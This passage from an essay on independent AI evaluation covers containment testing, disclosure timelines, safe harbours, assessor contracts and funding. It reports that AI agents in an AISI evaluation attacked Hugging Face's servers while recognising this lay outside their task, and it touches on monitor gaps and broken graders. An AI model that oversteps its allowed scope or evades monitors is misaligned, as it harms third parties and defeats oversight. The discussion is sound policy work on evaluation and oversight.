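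The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the job, and in last summer's incidents reaching that decision was the slow part. At AISI, the alert came after about three days, and stopping the runs took less than an hour. OpenAI's staff found the message board and let the run continue. The automatic stop is probably the more important change because it doesn't require the staff on duty to make a decision, although it covers only one kind of emergency.

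Using its own models lets OpenAI attack its containment constantly without showing the details to outsiders. But OpenAI then supplies the attacker, the target and the account of what happened. Without knowing more about the attacking models, outsiders would find it hard to interpret a report that the containment held. The attacking models may also share blind spots with the staff and models that built the defences, which is a reason to let others attack the containment too.

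### Permission and boundaries

People who attack a live system without permission may face legal action. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service can deter honest researchers, for example by prohibiting reverse engineering or automated data collection. They recommend a *safe harbour*, in which the developer promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the developer's rules for testing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would limit this protection to auditors who follow established practice, and would design it to avoid leaving a gap in liability.

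Some evaluators use advance notice of flaws to bargain with developers. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce may publish a flaw without first warning a developer that offers no safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers that want time to fix flaws a reason to promise not to sue.

A safe harbour can cover only the developer's own systems. OpenAI could authorise an attack on its own package service, but not on Hugging Face's servers, and its agents went from one to the other within days. An invitation that allows AI attackers therefore needs a boundary that an agent can't cross by mistake. The rules for Gray Swan's contest require a person to direct every agent. Kahn reports that anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is barred from that competition and later ones.

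This rule is sensible for a contest, but it would not work for an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, because nobody could watch them all. The organiser of such an evaluation has to rely on isolation and automatic stops, and should test both beforehand. A written scope is still useful, and AISI's agents had none for their internet access. But instructions alone are not enough, since many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

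### Time to repair

Transluce handles two categories of flaw differently. The first is the *security vulnerability*, a flaw that is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, that malicious people could use to do concrete harm in the near term, and that has a specific, feasible fix. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes no more than 60 days later, unless both sides agree to wait because the developer is making a genuine effort to repair the flaw.

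The second category, *behavioural flaws*, covers most problems with how a model acts, including behaviour that undermines evaluation results. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer would apply it in time, and whether a period of secrecy would protect the public or just keep people from choosing a safer product.

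Transluce wrote these categories for AI systems, and flaws in evaluation infrastructure do not fit them neatly. A hole in a sandbox is clearly a security vulnerability. The column H mistake is easy to fix, but it gives a malicious person little to exploit, and it harms the people who trust the score. By Transluce's reasoning, an auditor could justify publishing the mistake immediately so that those people can discount the score.

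Monitors are harder to classify. The 60-day limit makes sense for a single trick that the owner can patch. A gap that comes from the monitor's design may have no quick fix. If so, it fails the third condition and falls outside the 60-day rule, even though its details could be more dangerous to publish. Transluce could still withhold them under a separate exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good.

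A sixty-day limit would be tight for a large benchmark. The repairs to SWE-bench Pro would have taken one engineer about ten weeks of full-time work, and many academic benchmarks have no full-time maintainer. The owner of a private grader could reasonably accept a much shorter limit.

Longpre and Appel note that a flaw in one AI system often exists in similar ones, so publishing it before everyone has fixed it puts the remaining systems at risk. They propose a central organisation that would receive reports and pass them on to everyone affected. This would also be useful for evaluations, because many benchmarks run on shared harnesses and an auditor may not know who uses a given harness.

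Under another of its exceptions, Transluce may withhold some of its attacks, even from the developer, so that it can later check whether the repair works in general. This exception would suit graders particularly well, because a repaired grader often stops the attacks its owner has seen but not new ones.

Transluce designed its policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find, so developers know in advance what an evaluator will do with a flaw. But Transluce warns that a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following its policy, so its public commitments are least secure in closed assessments, where it sees the most.

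### Who decides what the public learns

OpenAI's contracts from 2025 gave the company nearly complete control over what assessors could publish. In the excerpts OpenAI published, assessors may use their work for research but need written approval before publishing it. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work, the output of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years but protects trade secrets for as long as they remain trade secrets. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and it lists reports that it allowed METR, Apollo and Irregular to publish.

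There are good reasons to give developers some control over what assessors publish. An assessor may misunderstand an unfamiliar system, and a report that describes a monitor's gaps before anyone has fixed them could help people avoid detection. Developers will also show outsiders less if they expect the published results to reveal trade secrets. Under the principles Constantin describes, developers get time to fix what assessors find before publication and may request redactions.

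Evaluators argue that a developer should not be able to decide which findings about its own safety become known. Brundage and colleagues complain that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The public can rarely tell whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Transluce adds that developers have a reason to fix problems when evaluators are free to publish, much as Anderson argued about software vendors.

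A publication delay and a right of approval can both be called protection for the developer, but a developer could use a right of approval to suppress a finding for good. A delay ends on a known date, after which everyone can read the finding. The need to repair a flaw justifies a delay but seems a weak argument for a permanent veto.

More recent agreements leave developers some control but let outsiders tell readers more about what is missing.

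| Arrangement | What outsiders could see | The developer's control | What outsiders may say about omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts published by OpenAI in 2025 | Early models, sometimes with raw reasoning | Written approval before publication | No such right in the published excerpts |
| Hugging Face investigation by Wijk and colleagues | The message board and about 1,300 transcripts | Could redact any non-public information | Whether OpenAI removed anything important that the report does not describe |
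| Transluce's pilot | Selected evaluations, transcripts and models | May request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo's pilot, as quoted by Mowshowitz | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | May request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |

Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. If the investigators and OpenAI had not agreed on how to describe an important omission, the investigators would have used this statement to tell readers that one existed. OpenAI limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had over 100, and the investigators marked the passages they had to paraphrase.

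The statement protects readers from undisclosed cuts, but they still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what is important. It also doesn't cover anything the investigators never saw. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the original plan allowed only two days on site. OpenAI later invited the team back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

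Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps casual or mistaken remarks from being published as fact, but it also means that readers may learn nothing of a worried employee's account except that some information is missing.

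The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. Most of the agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident were copies of such a model, and Wijk and colleagues were able to describe the agents' behaviour. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal-only model during its pilot, it could not publish the result. An evaluation that worked on released models but failed on a stronger internal one could look sound in the public report.

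Transluce will give the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators, and publishing a summary. A board committee can act on a finding that would be unsafe to publish. But the committee is part of the organisation under review, so outsiders still cannot check whether it acted.

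METR assessed several developers at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR then prepared a private report for each company and, once each had approved which of its non-public information could be disclosed, wrote the public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically rather than tie it to product releases, which should reduce the pressure to finish an assessment before a launch.

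### Payment and dependence

Bounties pay people only for finding flaws, which gives them a strong reason to look for problems but no reason to report that a system seems sound. Assessors have to be equally willing to report either result, so they need to be paid the same whatever they find. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the findings.

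METR and Transluce both refused payment for their recent work at OpenAI but still needed its resources. METR used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI is paying for Transluce's computing and providing its equipment. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Few nonprofits could afford to study evidence on this scale without such help, so refusing a fee makes them only partly independent of the lab.

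Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. They also want standard terms that would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They propose four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels beyond what current techniques and organisations can achieve. For now, even an embedded assessor has to trust some of the developer's records.

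Dependence on future access may matter more than money. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. These concerns affected some judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. A paid attacker who breaks a grader in front of its owner has less room for such compromises, because both can see the false score.
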